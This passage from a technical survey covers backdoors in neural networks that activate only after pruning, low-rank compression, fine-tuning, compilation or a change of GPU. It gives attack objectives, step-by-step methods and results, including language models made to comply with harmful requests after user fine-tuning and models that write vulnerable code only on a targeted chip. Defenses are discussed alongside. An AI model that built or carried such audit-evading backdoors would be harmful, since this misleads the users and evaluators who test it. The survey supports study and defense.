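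Restoring the compensating weights after pruning also worked when the researchers knew which ones they were, reducing harmful compliance under Wanda from 81–93% to 1–14%. A defender who has only the attacked checkpoint has to guess which weights to restore, and restoring the 5% with the lowest scores in that checkpoint left compliance at 36–75%. Someone with a trusted copy of the original model could calculate the right scores, but could also just prune that copy.

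Fine-tuning the pruned model on general instructions improves its performance but doesn't remove the attack. Adding examples of refusals brought harmful compliance in Qwen close to zero within five training steps. Both this remedy and the special sample text require the user to guess what kind of behavior the attacker planted. Quantizing the pruned model as well had little effect, and the attack's success rates stayed between 85% and 128% of their previous level.

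### How large a compression error has to be

Any compression-activated backdoor needs the compression to change the weights enough to change the output. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (January 2026) derives a minimum size for that change. Let m be the margin, the gap between a classifier's score for the correct class and its next-highest score. Let ‖Δθ‖ be the size of the compression error, the square root of the sum of all squared weight changes, and let L be the most that the scores can move per unit of weight change. Compression can change the predicted class only if

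m ≤ √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖

The factor √2 appears because the smallest change that closes a gap of m lowers one score by m/2 and raises the other by the same amount. This moves the scores a Euclidean distance of m/√2, and they can't move further than L · ‖Δθ‖.

The paper applies this to one image in a ResNet18 with a pruning-activated backdoor. The margin was 2.55 and L was about 564, so the class could not change unless the error exceeded about 0.0032. The error was below that limit with 10% of the weights pruned and above it with 11% pruned. The class did not change until 17% were pruned, when the error was nearly 30 times the limit, so an error far above the limit may not change the class.

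The paper calls its threshold provable, but it estimated L from how the network responds to very small weight changes, so the threshold in this example is also an estimate. The bigger problem for a defender is that the margin differs from input to input. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate the margin for images that contain it, and a safe result on clean images doesn't show that images with the trigger are safe.

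### Low-rank compression

Low-rank compression replaces a weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones. It starts by writing the matrix as a sum of simple pieces in order of size:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here the σ values are sizes and the u and v vectors are directions. Software keeps the first k pieces, where k is the rank, and discards the rest. In a classifier's final layer, this reduces the margin by

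s = Σ_{i>k} σᵢ · (δᵀuᵢ) · (vᵢᵀz)

where z is the layer's input and δ picks out the difference between the correct class's score and the runner-up's. The prediction changes if s exceeds m. A discarded piece has no effect if the input has no component along its v, or if the piece changes both classes' scores equally.

An attacker can use the components that low-rank compression discards to mask a backdoor, much as the pruning attack uses low-scoring weights. If the retained components give the attacker's class a lead of 2 and the discarded ones give the correct class a lead of 3, the full network chooses the correct class by a margin of 1, but the compressed network chooses the attacker's class by a margin of 2.

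On CIFAR-10, reducing the final layer from rank 10 to rank 8 raised attack success from about 10%, the level expected without a backdoor, to 95–98% in four networks. On Tiny ImageNet, going from rank 200 to rank 190 raised it from below 1% to at least 98%. Rank 190 would not save memory in ResNet18, because the two matrices that replace the layer would hold about 135,000 numbers, compared with about 102,000 in the original. At rank 100, which does save memory, attack success was still 99.3%.

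The evidence for language models is weaker. Phi-2, trained to answer questions about a passage, already gave the attacker's answer to 45.5% of triggered questions before compression, and low-rank compression raised this to 86.0%. For the smaller model RoBERTa, the paper reports an increase from 1.0% to 99.7%, but its low-rank figures for the attacked model are identical to its pruning figures, so one set is probably a copying error.

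The bound also gives Phi-2 little practical protection. It predicts that outputs on the tested samples would stay the same down to about rank 2,100, but low-rank storage of the compressed 2,560-by-10,240 matrices saves memory only below rank 2,048. A less cautious estimate in the same paper puts the threshold near rank 1,900.

### The Tiny ImageNet quantization test

The same bound covers quantization, but it is far too strict to certify ordinary 8-bit models. If rounding errors are equally likely to be any size up to half a step, a step of s produces a total error of about s · √(n/12) across n weights. ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, so keeping the error below the 0.0032 from the pruning example would require a step of about 0.000003, which is much smaller than ordinary 8-bit steps.

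The paper also repeated the attack of Hong and colleagues. On Tiny ImageNet the attack success rates were:

| Network | 32-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.8% | 96.8% | 93.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.6% | 97.9% | 99.2% |
| ResNet18 | 1.3% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| VGG16 | 0.8% | 73.4% | 98.7% |

These results support the original findings, although few users would mistake the 4-bit MobileNetV2 for a sound model, because its clean accuracy fell from 41.6% to 12.4%. VGG16 was again the exception at 8 bits. On CIFAR-10, its backdoor stayed inactive, with a success rate of 12.8%. On Tiny ImageNet, the standard deviation of its success rate between runs was 47.5 points, which suggests that the attack worked fully in most runs and failed in at least one.

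## Backdoors activated by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, like compression, is a routine step that changes a model's weights after its publisher has tested it. Many users train a model further on their own data for a task such as answering medical questions. An attacker can design a backdoor that this training activates. The published safety scores were measured before the training, so they don't cover the weights the user runs.

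Fine-tuning is much harder for an attacker to predict than rounding, because the result depends on the user's private data and training settings. It also tends to weaken backdoors. Q-Misalign is designed only to survive fine-tuning, and *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies backdoors built to survive repeated fine-tuning. The attacks below, by contrast, have no effect until the user fine-tunes the model or changes its weights in some other way.

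### Latent backdoors in image models

Backdoors activated by fine-tuning go back at least to *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019). Developers often adapt a published image model by freezing its early layers and training only the last one or two on new classes. The attacker picks a class that the published model lacks, such as a particular person's face, and trains the early layers so that any image with the trigger produces nearly the same internal values as photos of that person. The attacker then restores the original output layer. Testing the published model doesn't reveal the backdoor, because the model has no output for that person. If a user later adds the person as a class, the new output layer learns to link those internal values to the person's name, which activates the backdoor. The trigger worked on 96.6–100% of images in four tasks, including traffic sign and face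 recognition. The attack depends on the early layers staying frozen. In the face recognizer, retraining any layer before the one the attacker had targeted reduced the success rate to 0%.

### Simulating the user's fine-tuning

Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Your Steps*, removed the need to guess a class or rely on frozen layers. They first released the work in May 2025 as *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs*. Their attack, FAB, trains a language model to behave well as released but to misbehave after a little more training. It minimizes

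λ₁ · KL(θ, θ_r) + λ₂ · L_m(ft(θ)) + λ₃ · L_m(θ + ε)

θ is the weights the attacker will release, and θ_r is a well-behaved reference model. KL measures how far apart the two models' output probabilities are, so the first term keeps the released model's outputs close to the reference model's. L_m is the loss on malicious answers. The second term rewards misbehavior after fine-tuning, where ft(θ) is the weights after a short simulated fine-tuning run. The third term rewards misbehavior after adding random noise ε, which stands in for fine-tuning runs that the attacker has not simulated.

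Calculating exactly how each released weight affects the fine-tuned model would take a great deal of computation, so the attack uses an approximation. Suppose simulated fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.30 to 0.32. The software calculates how to adjust the weight at 0.32 to make malicious answers more likely, then applies that adjustment to the original 0.30. The attacker still has to repeat the simulation at every training step, which makes the attack slower than ordinary fine-tuning.

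The attacker does not need to know the user's data. Gloaguen and colleagues' attack worked best when they simulated fine-tuning on the general-purpose Alpaca instructions. When they simulated fine-tuning on the dataset the user later chose, the attack almost always failed. They do not explain this result.

### Results on four datasets

The experiments used models with one to three billion weights and the three behaviors familiar from the quantization attacks. After each attack, the researchers played the part of the user and trained all the weights for 2,000 steps on one of four public datasets: Alpaca, CodeAlpaca (programming), OpenMathInstruct (mathematics) or PubMedQA (medical research). The table shows the share of outputs with the malicious behavior:

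| Behavior | Model | Before | Alpaca | Code | Math | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand name | Llama-3.2-1B, attacked | 0.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 27.5% | 48.3% |
| Brand name | Phi-2, attacked | 0.3% | 0.6% | 47.2% | 65.3% | 43.8% |
| Harmful compliance | Llama-3.2-1B, original | 13.9% | 10.6% | 32.6% | 19.8% | 8.8% |
| Harmful compliance | Llama-3.2-1B, attacked | 14.2% | 51.5% | 82.8% | 93.0% | 73.6% |
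| Harmful compliance | Llama-3.2-3B, original | 4.4% | 11.0% | 42.7% | 24.2% | 22.5% |
| Harmful compliance | Llama-3.2-3B, attacked | 3.1% | 55.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% | 92.1% |
| Refusal | Llama-3.2-1B, attacked | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 25.2% | – |
| Refusal | Phi-2, attacked | 4.6% | 6.0% | 8.7% | 21.7% | – |

The attack worked best at making models comply with harmful requests and worst at making them refuse harmless ones. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that most instruction datasets teach a model to answer, which counteracts planted refusals. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, the most general of the four datasets, suppressed both the refusals and the brand name.

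A user who tests the fine-tuned model only on its new task could miss these behaviors. The attacker can also add an input trigger. In one version, the fine-tuned model mentioned McDonald's in 40–68% of answers when the prompt contained a chosen keyword and in at most 0.4% when it did not.

Gloaguen and colleagues describe the effect on benchmark scores as small, but some losses were noticeable. The Llama-3.2-3B prepared for harmful compliance solved 42.7% of the HumanEval programming problems before any user fine-tuning, compared with 56.7% for the original. An attacker can make up for such losses by offering something the original lacks. The researchers built a compromised model that scored 48% on a test of Galician, against 42% for a standard model. After fine-tuning on medical data, the compromised model mentioned the brand in 92.3% of answers.

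### Accidental loss of safety training

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training even when nobody has tampered with the model. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found this in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat after training on ordinary instructions. The effect depends on the data, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites earlier work in which examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats weakened safety the most.

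Someone who supplies the training data could exploit this without touching the model. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) constructs harmless requests that a model at first refuses, pairs them with ordinary answers for training, and examines when the model's new willingness to answer extends to harmful requests.

To distinguish a planted backdoor from an accidental effect of fine-tuning, researchers use a control: they fine-tune the original, unattacked model on the same data with the same settings (the original-model rows in the table). Fine-tuning on code raised harmful compliance in the original Llama-3.2-3B from 4.4% to 42.7%, so nearly half of the attacked model's 89.9% could have arisen by accident. Across both models and all four datasets, the attacked model's compliance rate was 41 to 73 percentage points higher than the control's, which is strong evidence that the attack works. Gloaguen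 and colleagues also report rates more than eight times higher than the control's, but only for one model on the medical data. On code, the attacked models' rates were 2.1 to 2.5 times as high as the control's.

The brand name is easier to interpret, because the unattacked models mentioned it in at most 0.1% of answers after the same fine-tuning.

A user can run this control only with a trusted copy of the original model. Without one, a drop in safety after fine-tuning could have either cause.

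### User choices that weaken the attack

Gloaguen and colleagues varied the user's settings for the brand-name attack on Llama-3.2-1B, repeating each run five times. The table shows the average share of answers that mentioned the brand, for most of the settings they tried:

| User's choice | Medical | Code | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
| Five times as many steps | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
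| Starting with smaller steps (warm-up) | 18.8% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| Training a LoRA adapter only | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Double the learning rate | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| One-fifth of the learning rate | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| Adafactor optimizer | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| SGD optimizer | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The figures for the brand name don't support the paper's conclusion that the attack is remarkably robust. The full experiment tested nine alternatives to the standard settings on each of the three datasets, and the success rate exceeded 10% in only six of the 27 combinations. Even doubling the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, nearly eliminated the behavior. Gloaguen and colleagues argue more convincingly elsewhere in the paper that an attacker who publishes a popular model needs only some of its users to activate the backdoor.

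The attack also worked to some extent with two kinds of training it had not simulated. The brand appeared in 7–17% of answers after distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's output probabilities. It appeared in 12% after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

A backdoor with an input trigger may be less sensitive to the user's fine-tuning settings. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues attacked CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using a similar simulation and a nearly invisible pattern added to the image as the trigger. The trigger worked on less than 1% of images before fine-tuning and more than 99% afterward, on five datasets the attacker had not used. The success rate stayed at 94% or higher when the researchers changed the optimizer, the learning rate or the fine-tuning method, including LoRA.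 Fine-tuning may do little to remove the response because a user's clean images never contain the trigger, whereas training on ordinary answers directly counteracts an advertisement that appears without a trigger. The attack also passed seven backdoor detectors, but Li and colleagues attribute this to the backdoor being inactive before fine-tuning, so the result does not show that a scan of the fine-tuned model would miss it.

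BadBone, another attack on image models, also requires two conditions. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, the input must contain a trigger, and the user must adapt the model through prompt learning, an alternative to full fine-tuning that uses fewer resources.

### Quantization and noise as quick tests

FAB models can also turn malicious without fine-tuning. When Gloaguen and colleagues quantized the attacked Llama-3.2-1B to 4 bits, it mentioned the brand in 91.8% of answers, a higher rate than after fine-tuning on any of the four datasets. At 8 bits the rate was 0.4%. A version trained without the noise term reached 55.5% at 4 bits. The attacker did not target any number format, so it is likely that the released weights lie in a small region of good behavior and that any large enough change moves them out of it. Fine-tuning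 may activate the behavior less strongly because it also trains the model to give ordinary answers.

Random noise had a similar effect. A small amount left the rate at 0.6%, but larger amounts raised it to 98–99%. Noise is also a defense against quantization-conditioned backdoors, so a user who adds it for that purpose might activate this backdoor.

Gloaguen and colleagues suggest using both changes as tests, since quantizing a model or adding noise takes much less compute than fine-tuning it. They demonstrated this on one model and one behavior. An attacker who expected the tests could try to train the quantized and noisy copies to behave well, but this might also weaken the backdoor, because the noise term helps it work across different fine-tuning runs. Testing the fine-tuned model itself is more direct, and a user could do this early in fine-tuning, since the behavior appeared within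 a few hundred steps in these experiments.

### Replication on larger models and agents

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* pointed out in May 2026 that FAB was costly to run and that its inventors had tested it only on models with up to three billion weights. Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*, have since reproduced it independently on larger ones. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as the user's data and measured compliance with harmful requests:

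| Attacked model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.0% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 61.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0% | 82.5% |

In the same control on Qwen3-4B, the unattacked model's compliance rose only from 0.5% to 9.5%, so accidental safety loss explains little of the attacked model's increase to 61.5%. After the mathematics problems, the researchers fine-tuned the attacked model on medical questions and then on code, and its compliance rose to 64.5% and then 73.0%.

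Lee and colleagues then adapted the attack to agents with three to eight billion parameters. For each input, they specified a safe action for the agent to take before fine-tuning and a harmful one for it to take afterward. They planted three kinds of harmful behavior, such as fraud and disinformation, in each model. In two text-based agents, harmful actions rose from at most 1% to 97–99% after fine-tuning on ordinary tool calls. In two agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, they rose from about 10% to 82–88%.

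### The LookAhead defense

The attacker has to make the released model behave well, and Lee and colleagues use that good behavior as a reference. Before fine-tuning, the user runs 50 harmful requests through the model and records its responses, which are normally refusals. The model also rewrites each request as a harmless one on the same subject. During fine-tuning, the LookAhead defense estimates where the next step would take the weights, then minimizes

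L_task + μ · average of [ max(0, ℓ(θ′) − ℓ(θ₀)) + max(0, k(θ₀) − k(θ′)) ]

L_task is the user's ordinary training loss, θ₀ are the released weights and θ′ are the predicted weights. The loss on the recorded response is ℓ when the model receives the harmful request and k when it receives the harmless version. The first penalty applies if a refusal becomes less likely on the harmful request, and the second applies if a refusal becomes more likely on the harmless one. Otherwise both are zero and fine-tuning proceeds as usual. The constant μ sets the strength of the penalties.

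The defense reduced harmful compliance in the three language models to 1–2%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the mathematics problems. The models refused 2–8% of harmless requests. Mixing the recorded refusals into the training data stopped the attack just as well, but the models then refused 20–56% of harmless requests. In the agents, LookAhead reduced the planted harmful actions to 0–6.4%.

The defense has small side effects on models without a backdoor. On the unattacked Qwen3-4B, it raised refusals of harmless requests from 3.6% to 9.6% and lowered mathematics accuracy from 73.2% to 71.1%, though it also prevented the accidental loss of safety. The choice of reference requests also limits the protection. Harmful requests test whether the model still refuses them, so a defense that uses them as its reference would probably not stop a planted advertisement from appearing in answers to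 ordinary questions.

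## Backdoors activated by compilers and by the choice of chip

Quantization, pruning and fine-tuning all change a model's weights. A compiler or a different chip can change the output slightly without changing the weights, because it performs the same additions in a different order. These differences are far smaller than those from 8-bit rounding, and developers usually ignore them. Since September 2025, four studies have shown that an attacker can build backdoors that these differences activate. As before, the attacker controls only the released weights, and the user's compiler and chip are genuine.

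### Why the order of additions matters

A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so a computer rounds the result of every addition. If it keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 again leaves 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. So in floating-point arithmetic, (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c).

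*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two chips producing different results for the same calculation. The calculation uses matrix multiplication to sum the squared entries of a 100 × 100 matrix in which every entry is 0.01. The exact answer is 10,000 × 0.0001, or 1. An Nvidia A100 gives 0.99999994 and an Nvidia H100 gives 0.99999905, because the two chips group the additions differently.

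Neural networks consist largely of such sums. A graphics chip splits each one into pieces, adds up the pieces in parallel and then combines them. The software splits the sum differently depending on the chip and the shape of the matrices. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same automatic search for the fastest method on three Nvidia GPUs, and it returned the same method on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. The matrix units in these chips also round intermediate results in undocumented ways that vary between generations. Even on one chip, the order of addition can change with the number of inputs processed together (the batch size).

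These differences can affect ordinary use. If a language model always picks the most likely token and the top two are nearly tied, the differences can change which one it picks, and the rest of its answer then diverges. Cooper and colleagues cite a finding from *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that a 16-bit model's accuracy on competition mathematics varied by up to 9% across 12 combinations of hardware and settings.

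### How compilation can activate a backdoor

A deep learning compiler translates a model into code optimized for particular hardware. One common optimization merges several operations into one. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which the original network computes (0.1x + 0.3 − 0.1)/√1.0 and the compiled one computes 0.1x + 0.2. The two formulas are mathematically equivalent, but the computer rounds at different points.

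Chen and colleagues measured how much three unmodified compilers (the PyTorch compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime) changed the outputs of three image classifiers. On 100 test images per classifier, the largest change in any output was between about one part in a million and one part in a trillion, and no image's predicted class changed.

To turn such a small change into a different answer, the attacker uses an activation function, the step between layers that decides which values pass through. A typical one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. The attack splits the network at its first activation layer and proceeds in three steps:

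1. The attacker designs an input trigger, a small patch in the corner of the image, that pushes the values entering this layer higher than any clean image does.
2. The attacker runs clean and triggered images through the first part of the network, both before and after compilation. For each channel, a search looks for a threshold that triggered images usually exceed after compilation, but that the other three combinations usually stay below. The attacker subtracts this threshold from the channel's values by adjusting the network's bias terms, the constants that it adds to each sum.
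3. The attacker retrains the second part of the network to give the attacker's answer when values pass the threshold and the correct answer otherwise.

Suppose the trigger drives one value to 0.5000001 in the original network and 0.5000003 in the compiled one, while clean images never push it above 0.4. Subtracting a threshold of 0.5000002 gives a negative number in the original network, which ReLU turns into zero. In the compiled network it gives 0.0000001, which passes through ReLU unchanged. Because this number is so small, the later layers must be trained to respond strongly to it.

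The third step minimizes

L(M₂(M₁(x) − V), y) + L(M₂(M₁(x_t) − V), y) + L(M₂(C₁(x) − V), y) + L(M₂(C₁(x_t) − V), y_t)

M₁ and M₂ are the two parts of the original network, C₁ is the compiled first part, and V is the set of thresholds. As before, x_t is an image with the trigger and y_t is the attacker's class. The four terms match the four requirements for a quantization-conditioned backdoor, with compilation in place of quantization. A compiled network doesn't provide the gradients that training needs, so the attacker uses the original M₂ in all four terms. This works because the original and compiled M₂ behave almost identically on the same inputs.

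The threshold is essential for making the backdoor depend on compilation. When Chen and colleagues left it out, the trigger worked on about 66% of images both before and after compilation.

### Results on six image classifiers

Chen and colleagues attacked six classifiers, each with three compilers on both an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU. The ranges below cover those six settings:

| Classifier | Dataset | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy after | Clean accuracy, unattacked |
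|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | CIFAR-10 | 10.4–10.8% | 100% | 87.4–87.8% | 88.6% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 9.7–10.0% | 100% | 90.1–92.8% | 93.0% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | 1.3–1.5% | 99.99–100% | 76.1–76.4% | 77.6% |
| VGG19 | CIFAR-100 | 1.0–1.1% | 99.9–100% | 72.5–73.0% | 73.3% |
| ResNet34 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.6–1.9% | 99.9–100% | 65.5–66.6% | 67.1% |
| ResNeXt29 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.6–1.1% | 96.6–100% | 63.5–63.8% | 65.7% |

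The paper's abstract reports a 100% attack success rate after compilation, which slightly overstates the weakest results. Before compilation, the rates were close to what an unattacked classifier would score by chance. On clean images, the original and compiled networks chose the same class at least 99.9% of the time, so a developer comparing them on ordinary test data would have found almost no difference.

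Four backdoor detectors (Neural Cleanse, SCAn, MM-BD and STRIP) gave the uncompiled networks scores similar to clean networks, but gave clearly more suspicious scores to networks with an ordinary backdoor. Chen and colleagues did not run the detectors after compilation, but a defender could try STRIP on the compiled networks, since it needs no gradients.

The attack carried over unevenly to compilers it had not targeted. The backdoor in a VGG19 prepared for ONNX Runtime on the Intel processor worked every time in all the other settings, while backdoors in some other networks failed in most of them. Backdoors transferred more often to the processor than to the GPU. An attacker can also prevent transfer. Chen and colleagues built a ConvNet whose backdoor worked 99.8% of the time with the PyTorch compiler on the GPU but stayed at chance level, 10.8%, in the other five settings, so testing the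 network with a different compiler would not have revealed it.

The method also worked on two small text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, with a harmless-looking sentence as the trigger. After compilation, the trigger succeeded 99% of the time on both a set of computer programs and a set of Yelp reviews. Before compilation, its success rate was within one percentage point of its rate on an unattacked model.

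Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor but didn't fully remove it. The attack success rate fell to 24.4% on ConvNet, 18.4% on VGG16 and 4.8% on ResNet18, compared with about 10%, 10% and 1% for clean networks. Chen and colleagues also considered formal verification, which proves that a compiler's transformations are logically correct. Existing tools don't address this attack, because the compiler makes no logical error and the rounding differences are unavoidable.

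### Near-ties in popular models

Chen and colleagues then looked for similar behavior in models that nobody had attacked. They took the 100 most-downloaded models in their Hugging Face sample, all of them image models, and compiled them with the PyTorch compiler on a GPU. For each model, they adjusted the pixels of 100 ordinary photographs until the two highest class scores were almost equal. In 31 models, compilation changed the answer, and the researchers could isolate a pattern of pixels that kept changing it at least 80% of the time when they randomized the rest of the image.

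These patterns, which the paper calls "natural triggers", are not evidence of tampering. Every classifier has boundaries between the classes it can predict, and a tiny numerical change can change the predicted class of an image close enough to a boundary. The search was designed to move images to such points. The 69 other models presumably have such points too, but the search missed them or this compiler did not change the predicted class there.

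The patterns also do much less than a planted trigger, which produces the attacker's chosen answer on almost any image. They only swap the model's top two classes, and they are large. In one example, the researchers could randomize 25,373 pixels, which would leave a pattern covering about half the image if it was the usual 224 by 224 pixels. The paper doesn't explain why a near-tie survives that much randomization, which is surprising because changing thousands of pixels would normally move the scores far more than compilation does.

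The survey shows that matching answers on ordinary test images don't guarantee matching answers on other inputs. This is a reliability problem for any compiled model, but an attacker who controls the weights can also choose where the near-ties are.

### Backdoors that depend on the chip

Möller and colleagues use that idea. Their attacker picks one image, adds no trigger to it, and alters the model so that it classifies the image correctly on one GPU and wrongly on another. If a company develops on one kind of chip and serves users on another, its engineers might be unable to reproduce a wrong answer on their own machines.

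The first step brings the chosen image close to the model's decision boundary. Working on a single GPU, the attacker retrains the model to minimize

α · (y₁ − y₂) + β · max(0, y_o − y_c) + γ · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here y₁ and y₂ are the two highest class scores for the image, y_c is the score of its original class, and y_o is the highest score of any other class. The first term pushes the top two scores toward a tie, and the second keeps y_c from falling below y_o. The third keeps the new weights θ close to the original weights θ₀, so that other images are unaffected. The constants α, β and γ balance the terms.

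The second step searches for a version of the model on which the two chips disagree. Gradients can't guide this search because rounding differences don't change smoothly with the weights. The attacker makes many slightly different copies and runs them on both chips. Some copies have their weights reordered in a way that leaves the result mathematically the same but changes the order in which the chip performs the additions. Others have a few flipped bits. The attacker discards copies that lose too much accuracy and alternates between the two steps until a copy works.

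On a vision transformer (ViT), the near-tie alone, without the search, succeeded 56% of the time. Adding reordered copies raised the success rate to 90%, adding copies with flipped bits instead raised it to 94%, and adding both raised it to 96%.

### Results on five GPUs

The experiments used three image models trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, and five Nvidia GPUs. For each pair of GPUs, Möller and colleagues made 100 attempts, each with a different randomly chosen image. The table shows the average success rate of each GPU with its four possible partners, using 32-bit arithmetic:

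| GPU | ViT | ResNet-18 | EfficientNetV2-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| A100 | 98% | 75% | 100% |
| A100, partitioned | 98% | 75% | 100% |
| A40 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Quadro RTX 6000 | 94% | 100% | 100% |

Both 75% figures reflect the attack's failure on one pair of chips, the A100 and the partitioned A100, which software has divided into virtual GPUs. On ResNet-18, the two produced exactly the same bits, so the attack had no difference to exploit. It succeeded every time when either chip was paired with one of the other three. On the other two models, partitioning changed the arithmetic enough for the attack to work, so even two chips of the same type may not compute identical results.

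The backdoored models kept a median of 99.8% of their original accuracy. With 16-bit arithmetic, the success rates were at least as high.

The attacker can also single out one type of chip. When the model had to give the wrong answer on one GPU and the right answer on all the others, the attack succeeded 90–99% of the time on ResNet-18 and EfficientNetV2-S. On ViT, it succeeded 90–93% of the time for the two A100 versions and 64–69% for the other three chips.

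The attack is limited mainly by the number of images it can target. Each image needs its own near-tie, and these trade off against one another and against the model's general accuracy. The success rate stayed above 50% for up to four images, but the attack was ineffective with larger sets. The attacker therefore has to know in advance which images matter, such as the photograph of a particular person, and get almost exactly those images into the system.

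### Defenses against the chip attack

Möller and colleagues took the backdoors that had worked and tested how many survived common changes:

| Change | ViT | ResNet-18 | EfficientNetV2-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed precision | about 25% | about 10% | about 20% |
| One step of fine-tuning | 6.0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Three steps of fine-tuning | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0% |

Fine-tuning on clean images was by far the most effective defense. A single step moves the weights enough to break the near-tie, and the attacker can't restore the tie after publication. Mixed precision, which runs parts of a 32-bit model in 16 bits, removed most of the backdoors but left too many to be reliable. When the batch size changed, the backdoors could keep working nearly every time or stop almost completely, depending on the model and the pair of chips.

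Adding enough random noise to each image also disrupted the backdoors. They kept working with noise of up to about 1,000 times the smallest step between neighboring floating-point numbers, then failed quickly as the noise increased. For pixel values between 0 and 1, that threshold is at most about 0.0001, much less than one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so noise strong enough to disrupt the backdoor should reduce accuracy only slightly. Resizing an image or saving it again with compression would probably disrupt the backdoor too, unless the attacker had planned for those exact steps.

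### Extending both attacks to language models

A near-tie on one chosen input is of limited use against a language model, because users write their own prompts. Two studies from 2026 instead train the model to amplify the numerical difference on any prompt.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations*, attack models that users run through an optimizer such as the PyTorch compiler. They find a layer whose internal values differ consistently between normal and optimized execution, then edit part of that layer to increase the difference. They then fine-tune the later layers so that the model gives the attacker's answer only when it is optimized and the prompt contains a trigger word.

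The researchers tested seven models with one to eight billion weights on four tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence or the safety of a medical treatment. On prompts with the trigger, the models gave the attacker's answer 85.1% of the time with the PyTorch compiler, compared with about 11% in normal execution. That comparison is more informative than the 50% expected from guessing, since every task had only two possible answers. When the researchers moved the compromised models to vLLM, the success rate fell to 55.3%.

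The attack was much weaker with CUDA Graphs, a feature that mainly reduces the delay in starting GPU operations. Its average success rate was 61.7%, but the detailed results show that the model also gave the attacker's answer about 41% of the time under normal execution. An auditor who knew the trigger would easily have noticed this.

Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *FloatDoor*, make the chip the only trigger. They first measured Qwen3-4B's internal values on 23 platforms, including Nvidia GPUs, Google's AI chips and ordinary processors. Averaged over their prompts, only two pairs of processors were indistinguishable. Their attack then trains two adapters and merges them into the model. The first amplifies the difference between two platforms A and B by minimizing

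max(0, m − w · (h_A − h_B))

h_A and h_B are the model's internal values on the two platforms at the point where its answer begins, w is a direction that the attack learns, and m is the required separation. Two further penalties keep the internal values from growing too large and preserve the model's normal answers. The first adapter leaves the early layers unchanged, because editing them could erase the small natural differences on which the attack depends. The second adapter teaches the later layers to behave differently depending on which platform they detect.

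As a demonstration, the model began each answer with an invisible character that identified the platform, which was correct in 92–99% of answers, depending on the platforms. In a more harmful version, Qwen3-8B wrote vulnerable code in 49.0% of tests on the target A100 and 15.7% on an auditor's H200. The rate was 11.8% before the researchers added the second adapter. The tests deliberately used coding tasks prone to security flaws, so these rates don't describe ordinary programming requests. General benchmark scores changed by less than two points.

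### How far each attack reaches

| Attack | Activated by | Inputs affected | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Compilation and a trigger | Almost any input with the trigger | The compiler, unless the attack transfers |
| Möller and colleagues | The chip | Up to about four chosen images | The chips and the exact images |
| Wang and colleagues | Optimized execution and a trigger | Most prompts with the trigger, in two-answer tasks | The optimizer |
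| Loose and colleagues | The chip | Any prompt of the targeted kind | The user's platform and the auditor's |

The compiler attack on image classifiers is the most reliable, but somebody has to place the trigger in the input. The chip attack on images needs no trigger and affects so few inputs that random testing would almost never find it. *FloatDoor* has the widest reach, since every user of the target platform who asks for code is exposed. That also makes it the easiest of the four to detect by testing on the right chip, because even a modest set of coding tasks should reveal a rise from 15.7% to 49.0%.

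### Higher precision and a fixed order of additions

All four attacks depend on numerical differences, so one possible defense is to reduce or remove them. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* introduced LayerCast, which stores a model's weights in 16 bits but computes in 32 bits to make the differences smaller. When Loose and colleagues ran their fingerprinting model entirely in 32 bits, the share of prompts on which both platforms produced their assigned characters fell from 100% to zero. Pruning 10% of the weights also reduced it to zero, with almost no loss of utility. They did not test either change against an attacker who had prepared for it.

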